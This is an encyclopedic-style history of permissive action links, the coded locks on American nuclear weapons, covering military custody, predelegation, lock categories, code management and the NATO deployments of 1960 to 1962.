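# Permissive action links and military resistance to use controls on nuclear weapons

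## Who controlled American nuclear weapons before the locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon. It blocks arming until someone enters the right code, and the people who hold the code are normally higher in the chain of command than the weapon's crew. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe. Many American and allied officers disliked them, and some services kept them off their weapons for decades. PALs are one form of use control, which includes any hardware or procedure meant to prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

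For the first fifteen years of the nuclear age, the United States had no such locks on its weapons. It hardly needed locks at first, because a civilian agency kept the bombs and the armed services had to ask for them. By 1960 the services held most of the stockpile, many weapons sat on allied bases, and the newer ones were complete and nearly ready to fire. A few senior commanders also had the president's permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him.

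This history now comes up in debates about military AI, where one proposal is to build systems that refuse unauthorized or unlawful orders. An officer who fears that such a system would also refuse a legitimate order has much the same worry that earlier officers had about the locks.

### From civilian to military custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that designed and built American nuclear weapons until 1975. Custody meant physical possession of a weapon and responsibility for it, as distinct from the ability or the authority to use it. The president could direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Until he did, the air force, which planned to drop the bombs, did not have any.

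In the summer of 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer custody of atomic bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to the military. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, describes his case. Forrestal argued that divided responsibility invited confusion if an attack came, and that the crews who would deliver the bomb had to know its defects and trust it. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the bomb was no ordinary weapon and that its custody affected the president's constitutional powers. Truman had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one. He heard both men on 21 July and ruled for the AEC two days later. Truman publicly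 cited public policy, but Forrestal wrote in his diary that the coming election also played a part. Distrust of the services probably did too. In May, Truman had given each of the service chiefs a written reprimand. His budget director, who saw this, told Lilienthal that giving atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services was a terrible prospect.

In early atomic bombs, the fissile material that produces the nuclear explosion sat in a capsule separate from the high explosive and electronics, so the AEC could give the military most of a bomb without giving it a working one. In June 1950 it handed over 90 of these nonnuclear assemblies for training. The Korean War began that month, and by the end of July there were 89 assemblies in Britain. The capsules stayed in the United States, ready to follow by air. In April 1951 Truman released nine complete bombs to the Air Force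 chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, whom he named his personal representative for the transfer. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Truman did not consult the AEC first, and the bombs were meant for Guam.

The AEC's chairman had conceded a month earlier that AEC custody meant little, since the military already did so much of the work. Yet when the AEC and the Pentagon's liaison committee proposed giving the services enough capsules to match the assemblies they held, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services, rejected the offer as untimely without explaining why. President Eisenhower approved the matching for Guam and aircraft carriers in June 1953. Complete weapons could go to Britain and Morocco from April 1954, and to West Germany two months later.

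After that, the Defense Department's share of the weapons grew quickly. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the department held 9 weapons in 1953, while the AEC held 1,152. The department held 1,358 of 3,620 in 1956, a little over half in 1958, and 8,337 of 12,305, about two-thirds, in 1959.

The AEC lost the rest in a series of small concessions. Its own chronology of them reached McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, in 1961, attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. Belk, a White House staff member, complained in the memo that the AEC seemed to be arguing for keeping custody and had chosen a poor way to do it, but the chronology is still useful. The AEC objected to giving up thermonuclear weapons, and in August 1955 Eisenhower let it keep custody of some of those already dispersed. In April 1956 a presidential directive provided for automatic transfer of the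 whole stockpile in an emergency, and by June the AEC's "custodians" at the bases could be military officers whom it had designated. Under the agreement that the AEC and the Department of Defense signed to carry out the directive, the commanders who could start a transfer by declaring a defense emergency included the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and later the land-based missiles. The president was to get a report that the transfer had begun. By the directive for fiscal years 1960 and 1961, the AEC kept less than a tenth of the stockpile.

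### Sealed warheads

The loss of custody would have mattered less if the capsules had still been kept separate from the bombs. William Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, the AEC laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems. His *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) explains that separating the capsule gave absolute protection against a nuclear explosion except in the case of deliberate human action. Even a crew bent on misuse had to get the capsule from the AEC's custodian, a fairly junior civil servant who lived as a guest on a military-run site. The early batteries were also an unintended obstacle, because crews had to charge them and a charge lasted less than a month.

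In the mid-1950s weapon designers removed both obstacles. The Los Alamos laboratory conceived the sealed pit, in which the factory permanently encloses the fissile material inside the high explosive. This design made better use of scarce material, and crews no longer had to assemble anything. Sandia added thermal batteries, which stay inert until an electrical pulse heats them and can be stored almost indefinitely. Engineers called the result a "wooden bomb" because in theory it needed no more care than a piece of wood. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25, went into production in 1957 for the Genie, an air-defense rocket carried by fighter aircraft.

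Each new weapon now always held everything it needed for a nuclear explosion. Designers could no longer rely on physical separation, so they aimed for no more than one chance in a million that a severe accident would produce a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, worried enough about the W25 to prompt a review by a board of officers. In early 1957 the board reviewed fourteen sealed-pit projects and made eighteen recommendations. The effort went mostly into switches and sensors that would keep a dropped or burning weapon from arming itself, which do little to stop a person who means to fire the weapon and knows the procedure.

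Stevens also says that engineers could set a numerical target for accidents but not a meaningful one for deliberate misuse, because the risk of misuse depends on who is trying and how. By his account, use control became a serious concern only in the late 1950s, when the United States moved weapons forward to allied territory.

### Weapons on allied soil

The Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) lists bombs, Honest John rockets, shells for 8-inch howitzers, Nike Hercules air-defense missiles and Jupiter ballistic missiles among the weapons deployed abroad. Most of these reached their host countries between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s. Allied forces were to fire many of them, but American law forbade the government to hand nuclear weapons to another country. Under a "dual key" arrangement, the ally therefore owned and manned the aircraft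 or missile while American troops kept custody of the warhead, and neither could act alone.

The Thor missiles stationed in Britain used two physical keys. A Royal Air Force officer turned one to launch the missile, and an American officer turned the other to arm the warhead. Elsewhere the American "key" was usually a detachment of soldiers who guarded the warheads and would release them when ordered. The paperwork for release was ready in advance. In December 1959 the Defense Department sent the White House a revised emergency file, partly so that field commanders would have the authority to make atomic weapons available to NATO, and a copy went into the president's emergency pouch (Defense Department 1959).

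Dual key relied on the old separation between the weapon and the means to use it, which sealed warheads had eroded. Once a complete warhead sat on an allied aircraft or missile, the American share of control depended on the guards beside it. Members of Congress went to see this weakness for themselves in 1960. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, concludes that the first purpose of the coded locks was to stop an ally, rather than an enemy, from using an American weapon.

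### Permission in advance

Eisenhower also authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances without a fresh order from him, which is known as predelegation. The practice stayed secret for decades. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made public the documents that proved it.

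Advance authorization to use nuclear weapons began in the mid-1950s with the air defense of the United States, according to the National Security Archive. A commander facing incoming bombers might have only minutes to respond, and American plans called for thousands of nuclear air-defense weapons. On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader authorization, which covered situations such as a nuclear attack on the United States that had already begun while the president was out of reach. Turning it into orders took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower himself was uneasy about it. A record obtained by the National Security Archive shows him worrying that senior commanders would, without asking him, pass the authority down to subordinates such as the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe.

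In late 1959 the orders went to the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed a commander to act when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president. The companion order, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required that bomber crews on a retaliatory mission know they might be called back, and that a commander firing from friendly territory respect agreements with the host country. But the commander who would act also judged whether there was time to reach the president. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a big Russian move could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and Johnson approved an updated set in 1964.

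Predelegation gives a commander advance permission to fire, but he cannot fire a locked weapon without the code. Anyone who installs a lock must therefore either give him the code beforehand or accept that he may be unable to fire when he needs to.

### Iklé's case for coded locks

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, the Air Force's think tank, addressed the danger that someone inside the system might deliberately set off a weapon. His *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and using environmental sensors more widely. These sensors keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the motions of a real delivery. The Genie, for instance, had to speed up and slow down as it would in flight. Sensors therefore help most with accidents, while coded locks are meant to prevent deliberate unauthorized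 use.

In a later recollection reposted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé said that before 1957 American weapons had no safety locks and that sometimes a single airman had access to a weapon. He had recommended coded locks and the two-person rule, which requires that no one carry out a critical step alone. The rule is cheap and works against a lone madman, who would need an accomplice. It does not stop two people who agree to act together, an allied unit that overpowers the American guards, or a crew that obeys a commander who has no authority to give the order.

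Iklé credited General Curtis LeMay, the former head of SAC, with forcing through all of Iklé's recommendations. That may be true of two-person control, but it can hardly be true of the coded locks, since they reached American weapons only in the 1960s and the Air Force was among the services that resisted them.

### Always and never

The military had a serious reason to resist use controls. A government wants a nuclear weapon to always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise, which is known as the always/never problem. Almost any barrier against accidental or unauthorized use could also stop the weapon from working when ordered, because the barrier can jam, or the person who can remove it may be dead or out of contact.

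Officers and civilian leaders tend to weigh the need to fire when ordered and the need to prevent unauthorized use differently, largely because of their jobs. An air commander is responsible for whether the bombers carry out the war plan. He trains for the day the order comes, and he may believe that a force that might not fire will fail to deter anyone. A president is responsible for the whole country, in peacetime as well as war, and would have to answer for an unauthorized detonation no matter who caused it. In 1953 the AEC estimated that a presidential order to release weapons would reach a storage site in twelve minutes. The Pentagon replied that this assumed ideal conditions and that widely scattered people would be hard to notify in an emergency.

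The split is only a tendency. Eisenhower approved predelegation as a civilian president, if one with a general's past, and the Joint Chiefs once turned down capsules that civilians had offered them. Nor did civilian engineers always put "never" first. Stevens tells of a Sandia vice president in the 1950s who would not let a delivery date slip so that his staff could fix a faulty safety switch. (They fixed it in time anyway.)

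Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, named two ways of controlling a nuclear force in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Under assertive control, civilian leaders hold the weapons or some necessary part of them, insist on fresh orders, and accept some loss of readiness. Under delegative control, they hand weapons and authority to officers and rely on their professional judgment, which favors "always". In these terms, the 1946 Act was assertive, and the United States moved gradually toward delegation during the 1950s. A coded lock lets civilians return to assertive control without taking the weapons away, because the officer keeps custody while somebody else keeps the means of arming.

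Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on estimates as well as loyalties. In an invented example, a lock cuts the annual chance of an unauthorized use from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, but adds a 2 percent chance that an authorized use fails. The lock therefore lowers the annual risk of unauthorized use by 9 in 100,000. How much it raises the annual risk of a failed authorized use depends on how likely a real order is. If the chance of an order is one in a thousand each year, the increase is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. The table repeats this calculation for people with different views.

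| Who is judging (all figures invented) | Yearly chance of a real order | Chance the lock spoils it | Harm removed, per 100,000 | Harm added, per 100,000 | Wants the lock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian who thinks both disasters equally bad | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Commander who agrees, but expects war sooner | 1 in 50 | 2% | 9 | 40 | No |
| Commander who accepts the civilian's odds, but thinks a failed order ten times worse | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9 | 20 | No |
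| Commander who expects war sooner, with a better lock | 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 9 | 2 | Yes |

Everyone in the table reasons sensibly. One of the two commanders who refuse locks does so because of his view of the odds of war, and the other because of his view of what matters most, so an argument aimed at one would not persuade the other. The last row is encouraging for advocates of locks because it shows a commander changing his answer while his fears stay the same.

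There are no real figures for the chance of an unauthorized nuclear detonation. Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that none has ever happened, though there have been many accidents and close calls. That record gives little indication of how small the chance is. The risk of a lock failing is also hard to assess, because a failure could disable one bomb or all of them. By the early 1950s, with the stockpile growing, weapon designers accepted about one dud in a hundred, so a lock that occasionally jammed a single bomb would not have changed much. Commanders most feared a single failure that would disable the whole force at once. According to Elliott, if one headquarters holds all the codes, an enemy could make the entire stockpile useless by destroying that headquarters or merely cutting its communications, but the further down the chain of command the codes travel, the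 more likely someone is to leak or misuse them.

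## How a coded lock on a nuclear weapon works

For a nuclear weapon to go off, current has to pass from a battery through a series of switches to the detonators around the high explosive. In storage those switches are open, and a PAL adds one more, which closes only when someone enters the right code. The government keeps the locks' inner workings secret, but officials and engineers have published much about what the locks do and how crews use them.

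The lock began as a safety device. Environmental sensors did not help with atomic demolition munitions, which are in effect nuclear land mines, because soldiers carry them into place and they never make a flight that a sensor could detect. Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, invented an electromechanical switch that closed when it received a set series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses could take the place of the flight. According to Stevens, two of Wilkes's colleagues described such components in 1960 to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, in a routine safety briefing. Agnew later saw that if only certain people knew the series, the switch would also control who could use the weapon.

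### Unlocking a weapon

The first electromechanical lock opened with a four-digit code, which a headquarters above the weapon's crew normally held. The headquarters could send the code with the order to fire, or send it earlier in a crisis so that the crew could unlock the weapon and wait for the order.

When a crew receives a message, it first makes an authentication check to see whether the order comes from someone entitled to give it. Minuteman missile crews, for example, compare a code in the message with one in a sealed packet. They keep the packet in a safe with two locks, so that neither officer can open it alone.

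Two American custodians then ran a cable from a portable decoder to the weapon. Each knew only two of the code's four digits, an arrangement known as split knowledge, and entered them by turning knobs on the decoder. Small gears and cams inside the switch turned for thirty seconds to two and a half minutes before the arming circuit closed. Split knowledge builds the two-person rule into the code, because a custodian alone with the weapon and the decoder still lacks half the digits.

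The lock checks only whether the code is correct. The right digits close the switch even if the order is fake or unlawful, so the people handling the message have to determine whether the order is genuine and lawful.

Unlocking does not set off the weapon or fully arm it. The crew still has to launch or drop it, and the other switches have to close along the way. With the first model, the custodians had to unlock weapons on the ground, before the aircraft or missile left. The equipment was also clumsy by later standards. Stevens recalls that the demonstration set, with its electronics boxes and batteries, weighed about 25 pounds, and that his colleagues carried it on scheduled flights to Washington.

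Some weapons could not easily take the new switch. As a stopgap for certain bombs, the plan attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) called for technicians to fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the bomb needed in order to arm. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would go into safes that could destroy their contents.

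### The categories

Later locks had longer codes and functions beyond unlocking. Engineers sorted the locks into lettered categories. Public lists skip the letter E, and some writers also leave out category C, which may have been only a late version of B. Accounts of the early combination locks differ on the number of digits.

| Type | Code length | Known uses | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Demolition munitions, artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | Purely mechanical |
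| Category A | 4 digits | Pershing missiles | Electromechanical switch, opened with a portable decoder |
| Category B | 4 digits | Several types of bomb | Control from the cockpit; crews can check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later versions limit the number of tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Unclear | Limited tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Lance missiles, artillery shells, some B61 bombs | Several valid codes, training codes, codes that disable the weapon |
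| Category F | 12 digits | B61 bombs for fighter aircraft | As D, with a longer code; too many wrong entries disable the weapon |

Moving the controls to the cockpit let a pilot take off with a locked bomb and unlock it in the air. Crews no longer had to choose between unlocking every bomb on alert and keeping the aircraft on the ground until the code arrived.

A Category D lock can accept any of six unlocking codes. If a headquarters gives groups of weapons different combinations of codes, one short message can unlock one group and leave the rest locked, so a president can authorize a few weapons without making hundreds usable. A training code lets a crew practice the whole procedure and get a realistic response from the equipment while the weapon stays locked.

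Disablement is meant for a weapon that is about to fall into the wrong hands. In the 1960s, troops fastened explosive charges to the weapons' cases and practiced destroying them in place, with a fuel fire as the last resort. Stevens, who watched these drills in Europe, admired the troops' efficiency but knew little at the time about how such explosions spread plutonium. Command disablement lets custodians disable critical parts of the warhead instead. DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, lists it alongside PALs and active protection systems, which can disable a warhead when they detect tampering.

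By about 2005 the most capable locks were on the bombs that fighter aircraft carry. Elliott lists category F locks on three fighter-bomber versions of the B61, and category D locks on the B-2's bombs and on cruise missiles. This makes sense if the worry is that outsiders might get hold of a weapon, since the fighter bombs were meant for bases abroad.

### Guessing a code

Limiting the number of tries makes even a fairly short code hard to guess. If a lock has N equally likely codes, the first guess has a 1/N chance of being right. The second guess is needed only if the first was wrong, which has a chance of (N − 1)/N, and it then has a 1/(N − 1) chance of being right. Multiplying these gives 1/N again. Each further guess adds the same amount, so k different guesses have a total chance of k/N.

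The limit can also stop a crew that has the right code but enters it wrongly too many times. The table uses invented figures of five allowed tries and one wrong digit in every hundred entered.

| Code length | Possible codes | Chance that five random guesses include the right code | Chance that a crew with the right code gets it wrong five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 10.5 million |
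| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 1.5 million |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 200 billion | About 1 in 53,000 |

The last column is the chance of at least one slip in a single entry, raised to the fifth power. For twelve digits, the chance of a slip is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. A longer code makes a crew more likely to fail, but the risk stays far below the one dud in a hundred that weapon designers accepted in the early 1950s.

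These figures assume that each typing error is independent of the last, so they understate the risk of lockout. If headquarters sends the wrong code, or the code arrives garbled, every attempt will fail however carefully the crew types. The crew then has to get a new message before it runs out of tries. A commander who worries about lockout is therefore probably more worried about communications than about typing errors.

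Having several valid codes makes it possible to unlock weapons in groups, but it also raises the chance of a lucky guess. If any of six six-digit codes will open a weapon, five random guesses have about 30 chances in a million of succeeding, or 1 in 33,000. That is still small, but six times the figure in the table.

### Locks on warheads and locks on missiles

A PAL is part of the weapon, while a launch-enable code unlocks a missile's launch system but not its warhead. Writers often use "PAL" for both. The confusion goes back to the government's definition of a PAL, which covers a device that prevents "arming and/or launching" until someone inserts a code.

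Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist then at AT&T who studied PALs as a problem in cryptography, distinguished them more firmly from launch codes. In *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2004) responded to a claim that the Air Force had set its Minuteman launch code to all zeros by pointing out that this was a code for launching the missile. A PAL is inside the weapon's protective barrier and stays with the weapon, while a launch-enable code controls only the vehicle that carries the weapon.

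A detail in Elliott's account supports Bellovin. Elliott treats the Minuteman codes as PAL codes, but he notes that eight zeros imply an eight-digit code, which none of the usual PAL categories uses. He concludes that the nature of the locks on silo-based missiles is unclear. A different kind of lock would easily explain the mismatch.

DoD's manual also distinguishes PALs, which it describes as features of the warhead, from two other systems in the surrounding weapon system. The Positive Enable System requires a code before anyone can launch an intercontinental missile. The Code Enable System requires a code before the arming circuits of bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers will work.

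The PALs in a B-1's bombs had to be open before takeoff because the aircraft had no equipment for opening them in flight, but the crew still could not use the bombs until a further code arrived by radio. A bomber could therefore take off early in a crisis, to escape an attack on its base, while its crew remained unable to drop the bombs.

The two kinds of lock also guard against different people. A launch-enable code mainly stops the crew of a working missile from firing it on their own initiative. A PAL restrains anyone who gets hold of the warhead, including a thief, an enemy or an allied unit. A military service can therefore accept one kind and refuse the other, so a claim that some force "had no locks" needs checking against both.

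### Safety devices

Strong links are switches that keep a weapon from arming, so they are easy to mistake for use controls, but like environmental sensors, they guard against accidents. A burning aircraft or a lightning strike can send stray current through a weapon's wiring, and designers must keep it from reaching the detonators.

From the 1970s, American designers surrounded the critical electrical parts with a barrier against outside energy. The only ways through are strong links, sturdy switches that stay open in a crash or a fire. Each strong link closes only on a pattern of signals, typically 24 steps long, that no accident is likely to produce. One link responds to an operator's deliberate action and another to the motions of a real flight. Tests and analysis suggest that a single link fails to isolate the warhead less than once in a thousand severe accidents. If the two links fail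 independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is the standard that designers set for accidents. Designers also use weak links, which are parts the weapon cannot fire without, such as capacitors that melt at fairly low temperatures, and choose them to fail before the strong links do.

A strong link's pattern works a little like a code, but it does not have to be secret. Bellovin (2004) notes in a set of lecture slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, that the pattern is unclassified. Publishing it does not weaken the link's protection against accidents such as fires and crashes. A PAL's code must stay secret because the PAL has to stop unauthorized people.

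According to Stevens, Sandia always insisted on keeping safety switches and use-control switches separate, with no shared hardware and different teams of engineers. One reason is that they should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably headed to the target. A use-control switch should close as soon as possible after the crew receives proper authorization, so that the weapon is ready.

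One version of the B61 was the first bomb with the new safety hardware, but the aging F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe could not send the strong link its signal in flight. Stevens argued that the ground crew should send the signal when it entered the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as practicable. The Air Force chose instead to disable the strong link when crews loaded the bombs, so bombs on peacetime alert lacked one of their two main protections against accidents. The PAL still worked, but the bombs were less safe in a fire than their designers intended.

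### Who holds the codes

A coded lock needs an organization to choose the codes, record which code opens which weapon, send the codes to the right units, change them from time to time and test the equipment. When the first PALs went to Europe, two Sandia engineers, Don Cotter and Leon Smith, helped American officers there devise a system for storing the codes and releasing them on the president's authority. The colleagues who took over from them found problems with the batteries and chargers for the decoders, and stayed to help the troops sort out the equipment and procedures.

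Allied forces needed authority through two chains of command to use an American nuclear weapon. Under the procedure in DoD's manual, NATO commanders authorize the allied unit's mission, and American commanders authorize the custodians to transfer and release the weapon. The custodians hand it over only after a valid order has come through both channels. The coded lock adds another safeguard, because a weapon that changes hands without an order stays locked.

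According to Bellovin, the president carries a card of authorization codes, which prove that an order is really his. Contrary to common belief, neither the card nor the briefcase known as the "football" contains the PAL codes that unlock the weapons. Encrypted PAL codes are already at air bases, and Bellovin suggests that the order could carry the key to decrypt them. This last step is an informed guess, because he has never had a security clearance and says that he has nothing definite on how PALs work inside. If he is right, a code can be stored close to the weapon while a distant headquarters keeps the key needed to read it.

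Codes need changing whenever someone who should no longer know them might remember them. The Sandia LabNews article *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes the equipment used for this by the 1990s as devices built over 30 to 40 years for different weapons and users, which had become hard to maintain. Sandia began work on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995 and settled on its final approach in 1997.

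The system consists of nine pieces of software and five of hardware, with about 160,000 lines of code. In 1997 Sandia delivered one of the first parts to Europe, a cryptographic processor that looked like a large metal laptop, because older computers might mishandle the year 2000. All the field equipment fits in a kit the size of a small suitcase. American forces in Europe began using the complete system on 30 November 2001, and Sandia planned to replace the remaining equipment elsewhere by early 2004.

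The main advance was that the system, together with a modification to the B61 bomb, let staff change codes while keeping them encrypted throughout. According to Sandia LabNews, the process never exposes the PAL data. A technician can therefore give a weapon a new code without learning it, which removes one of the larger groups of people who might leak it.

The same switch can be used whoever is allowed to open the lock. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out in the White House papers of 1962 that the code "could be held at any echelon of command". A president could keep it in Washington. He could send it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready as it had been without a lock. Or he could keep the code in Washington in quiet times and release it to commanders as a crisis grew.

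This flexibility made the locks easier to accept but also easier to neutralize. A general who feared losing contact with Washington did not need to oppose the locks if he could get the codes stored at his own headquarters. Locks on the weapons therefore did not guarantee that the president controlled them, since that depended on where the codes were that day and who could read them.

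## Locks on nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, 1960 to 1987

The first coded locks on American weapons in Europe grew out of a dispute over the law on custody of the warheads. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members of the House and Senate, oversaw nuclear matters, and the Defense Department was legally required to keep it informed. In 1958 the committee had backed changes to the Atomic Energy Act that let the United States work more closely with its allies on nuclear arms, and had assured Congress that American forces would keep custody of the warheads. By 1960 its members suspected that American forces no longer had custody.

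In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, objected to how the Defense Department had handled the two-key arrangement. Defense officials had testified in 1958 that the nuclear parts of weapons would be kept apart from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. Under that arrangement, however, American warheads sat on allied missiles in advance, which Ramey thought gave the United States joint custody at most. The committee got official word of the arrangement only when it asked. The department kept the two-key system classified as secret even after newspapers and magazines had printed photographs of an American major with his key at the launch panel. Ramey accepted that there might be good military reasons for keeping warheads on missiles, but he thought the department should have explained them to Congress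 before it acted. The committee told its staff to study the question.

### What the committee saw in 1960

In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to Holifield's letter to Kennedy for the committee (1961). John Graham, an AEC commissioner, went with them, as did Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, whom the committee had hired as a consultant.

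Bellovin's web page *Permissive Action Links* quotes Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's description of an allied fighter-bomber on quick reaction alert, ready to take off at the first warning, on a runway in Germany or Turkey. It carried nuclear weapons that were ready for use, and a foreign pilot sat in the cockpit. The only American nearby was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

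Holifield explained his own worries two years later in a closed hearing, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962) transcribes. He thought the United States had in practice handed its weapons over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". Some of those nations had unstable governments or strong Communist parties, so he feared spies, saboteurs, and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which part of an allied army might seize the weapons. The committee had found that the Americans at one base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, at his headquarters in Paris.

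The subcommittee's report proposed at least two American guards for each weapon in transit, American vehicles to evacuate weapons in an emergency, and separate American and NATO communications networks. It also suggested new means of arming and disarming the weapons. The members objected that the bases did not operate as the law described, but they did not want to end nuclear sharing. Their list of possible arrangements ranged from sole American possession to the outright transfer of weapons to allied governments, and Holifield told Kennedy that they wanted to strengthen NATO, not abandon it.

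### Agnew's lock

According to Holifield, Agnew suggested during the tour that an electronic device could give Americans master control of the weapons. In January 1961 Los Alamos sent the AEC a memorandum in which Agnew described a prototype with a small decoder in a hard-to-reach place inside the weapon.

The prototype's only defense against tampering was its position inside the weapon, which anyone trying to bypass it would have to take apart and reassemble. Designers gave early locks some modest further protection by disguising the switch so that its purpose was unclear to anyone without the manual. They knew that a skilled person could wire around such a lock fairly easily. In 1961 Livermore, the country's other weapon design laboratory, began work on a system that would disable a weapon if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 its scientists had shown that the idea worked.

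Agnew then demonstrated a lock to officials in Washington, which gave them an alternative to taking the bombs off allied aircraft. Removal had been the obvious remedy for weak custody, but NATO commanders would have fought it hard. With a lock, the aircraft could stay on alert with their bombs while Americans withheld the code.

Accounts differ on what people first called the device. Bellovin (2004) gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link". Holifield used both "Prescribed Action Link" and "permissive link" in a September 1962 hearing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, from early 1961, already contains the term "interlock-permissive link". This makes it less likely that officials chose "permissive" later as a friendlier word for officers who disliked the locks. The names probably circulated together until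 official usage settled. By March 1963 the government was calling its program Project PAL.

### Kennedy's halt and the Berlin crisis

After Kennedy took office in January 1961, shipments of warheads for allied forces almost stopped. According to the National Security Archive, he and Bundy delayed the shipments until plans for the locks were under way, and Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons "actually conformed to law". About 500 warheads for allied forces were already in Europe.

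The halt applied only to future shipments. In August 1961 East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, and it looked possible that there would be a war in which the weapons already in Europe might matter. On 31 August Kennedy asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to have a task force under General Earle Partridge, which was already studying command and control, urgently review the nuclear weapons in NATO. He wanted advice on their custody and location, and on communications.

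Secretary of State Dean Rusk summarized Partridge's preliminary findings for Kennedy in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. Partridge judged that weapons meant for American forces were adequately protected, but recommended stronger measures against the seizure of weapons meant for allied forces. American field commanders already had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American headquarters in Europe. Partridge wrote that the "permissive link" would make such controls more effective and urged the AEC and the Defense Department to give it priority.

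Rusk was not satisfied with the report's treatment of where the weapons were. It approved Norstad's deployments in a single sentence, which Partridge's staff had added only after someone noticed that the draft ignored one of Kennedy's main points. According to a National Security Archive commentary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, Rusk advised Kennedy to press the Defense Department to look further.

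Norstad had told Kennedy that he wanted to prevent unauthorized use by keeping nuclear weapons away from front-line units, because troops about to lose a weapon might fire it rather than let the enemy destroy or capture it. He had also spoken of giving the weapons to special units under a high command, much as an army corps holds its heavy artillery back from its divisions. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state who reviewed NATO policy for Kennedy, had recommended that the Defense Department study both ideas. Acheson feared that without better safeguards a conventional battle would turn into nuclear war before a president had decided anything. Nobody on the task force knew of any action to carry out Norstad's ideas.

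The task force also feared that communications in Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use. Locks could not solve that problem and might make it worse. Rusk drafted a reply for Kennedy that welcomed faster work on the locks and promised interest in better communications. He hoped the locks might be ready before the Berlin crisis ended, but they were not.

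### A thousand more warheads

In the spring of 1962 the administration decided to resume warhead shipments before any lock was in place. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric explained the decision to senior members of the Joint Committee on 1 May, in a meeting that a State Department official recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). Allied forces would receive about 1,000 more warheads (125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defense), bringing their total to roughly 1,580 by July.

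Kennedy had ordered that the Jupiter missiles get locks first, followed by other weapons. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, said work on the Jupiters could begin that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following fall. Holifield asked whether the locks would be in place before the new warheads went out, and Gilpatric said no. The administration had held up warheads for over a year because it lacked confidence in their control, but it was now sending twice as many as before and relying on locks it did not yet have.

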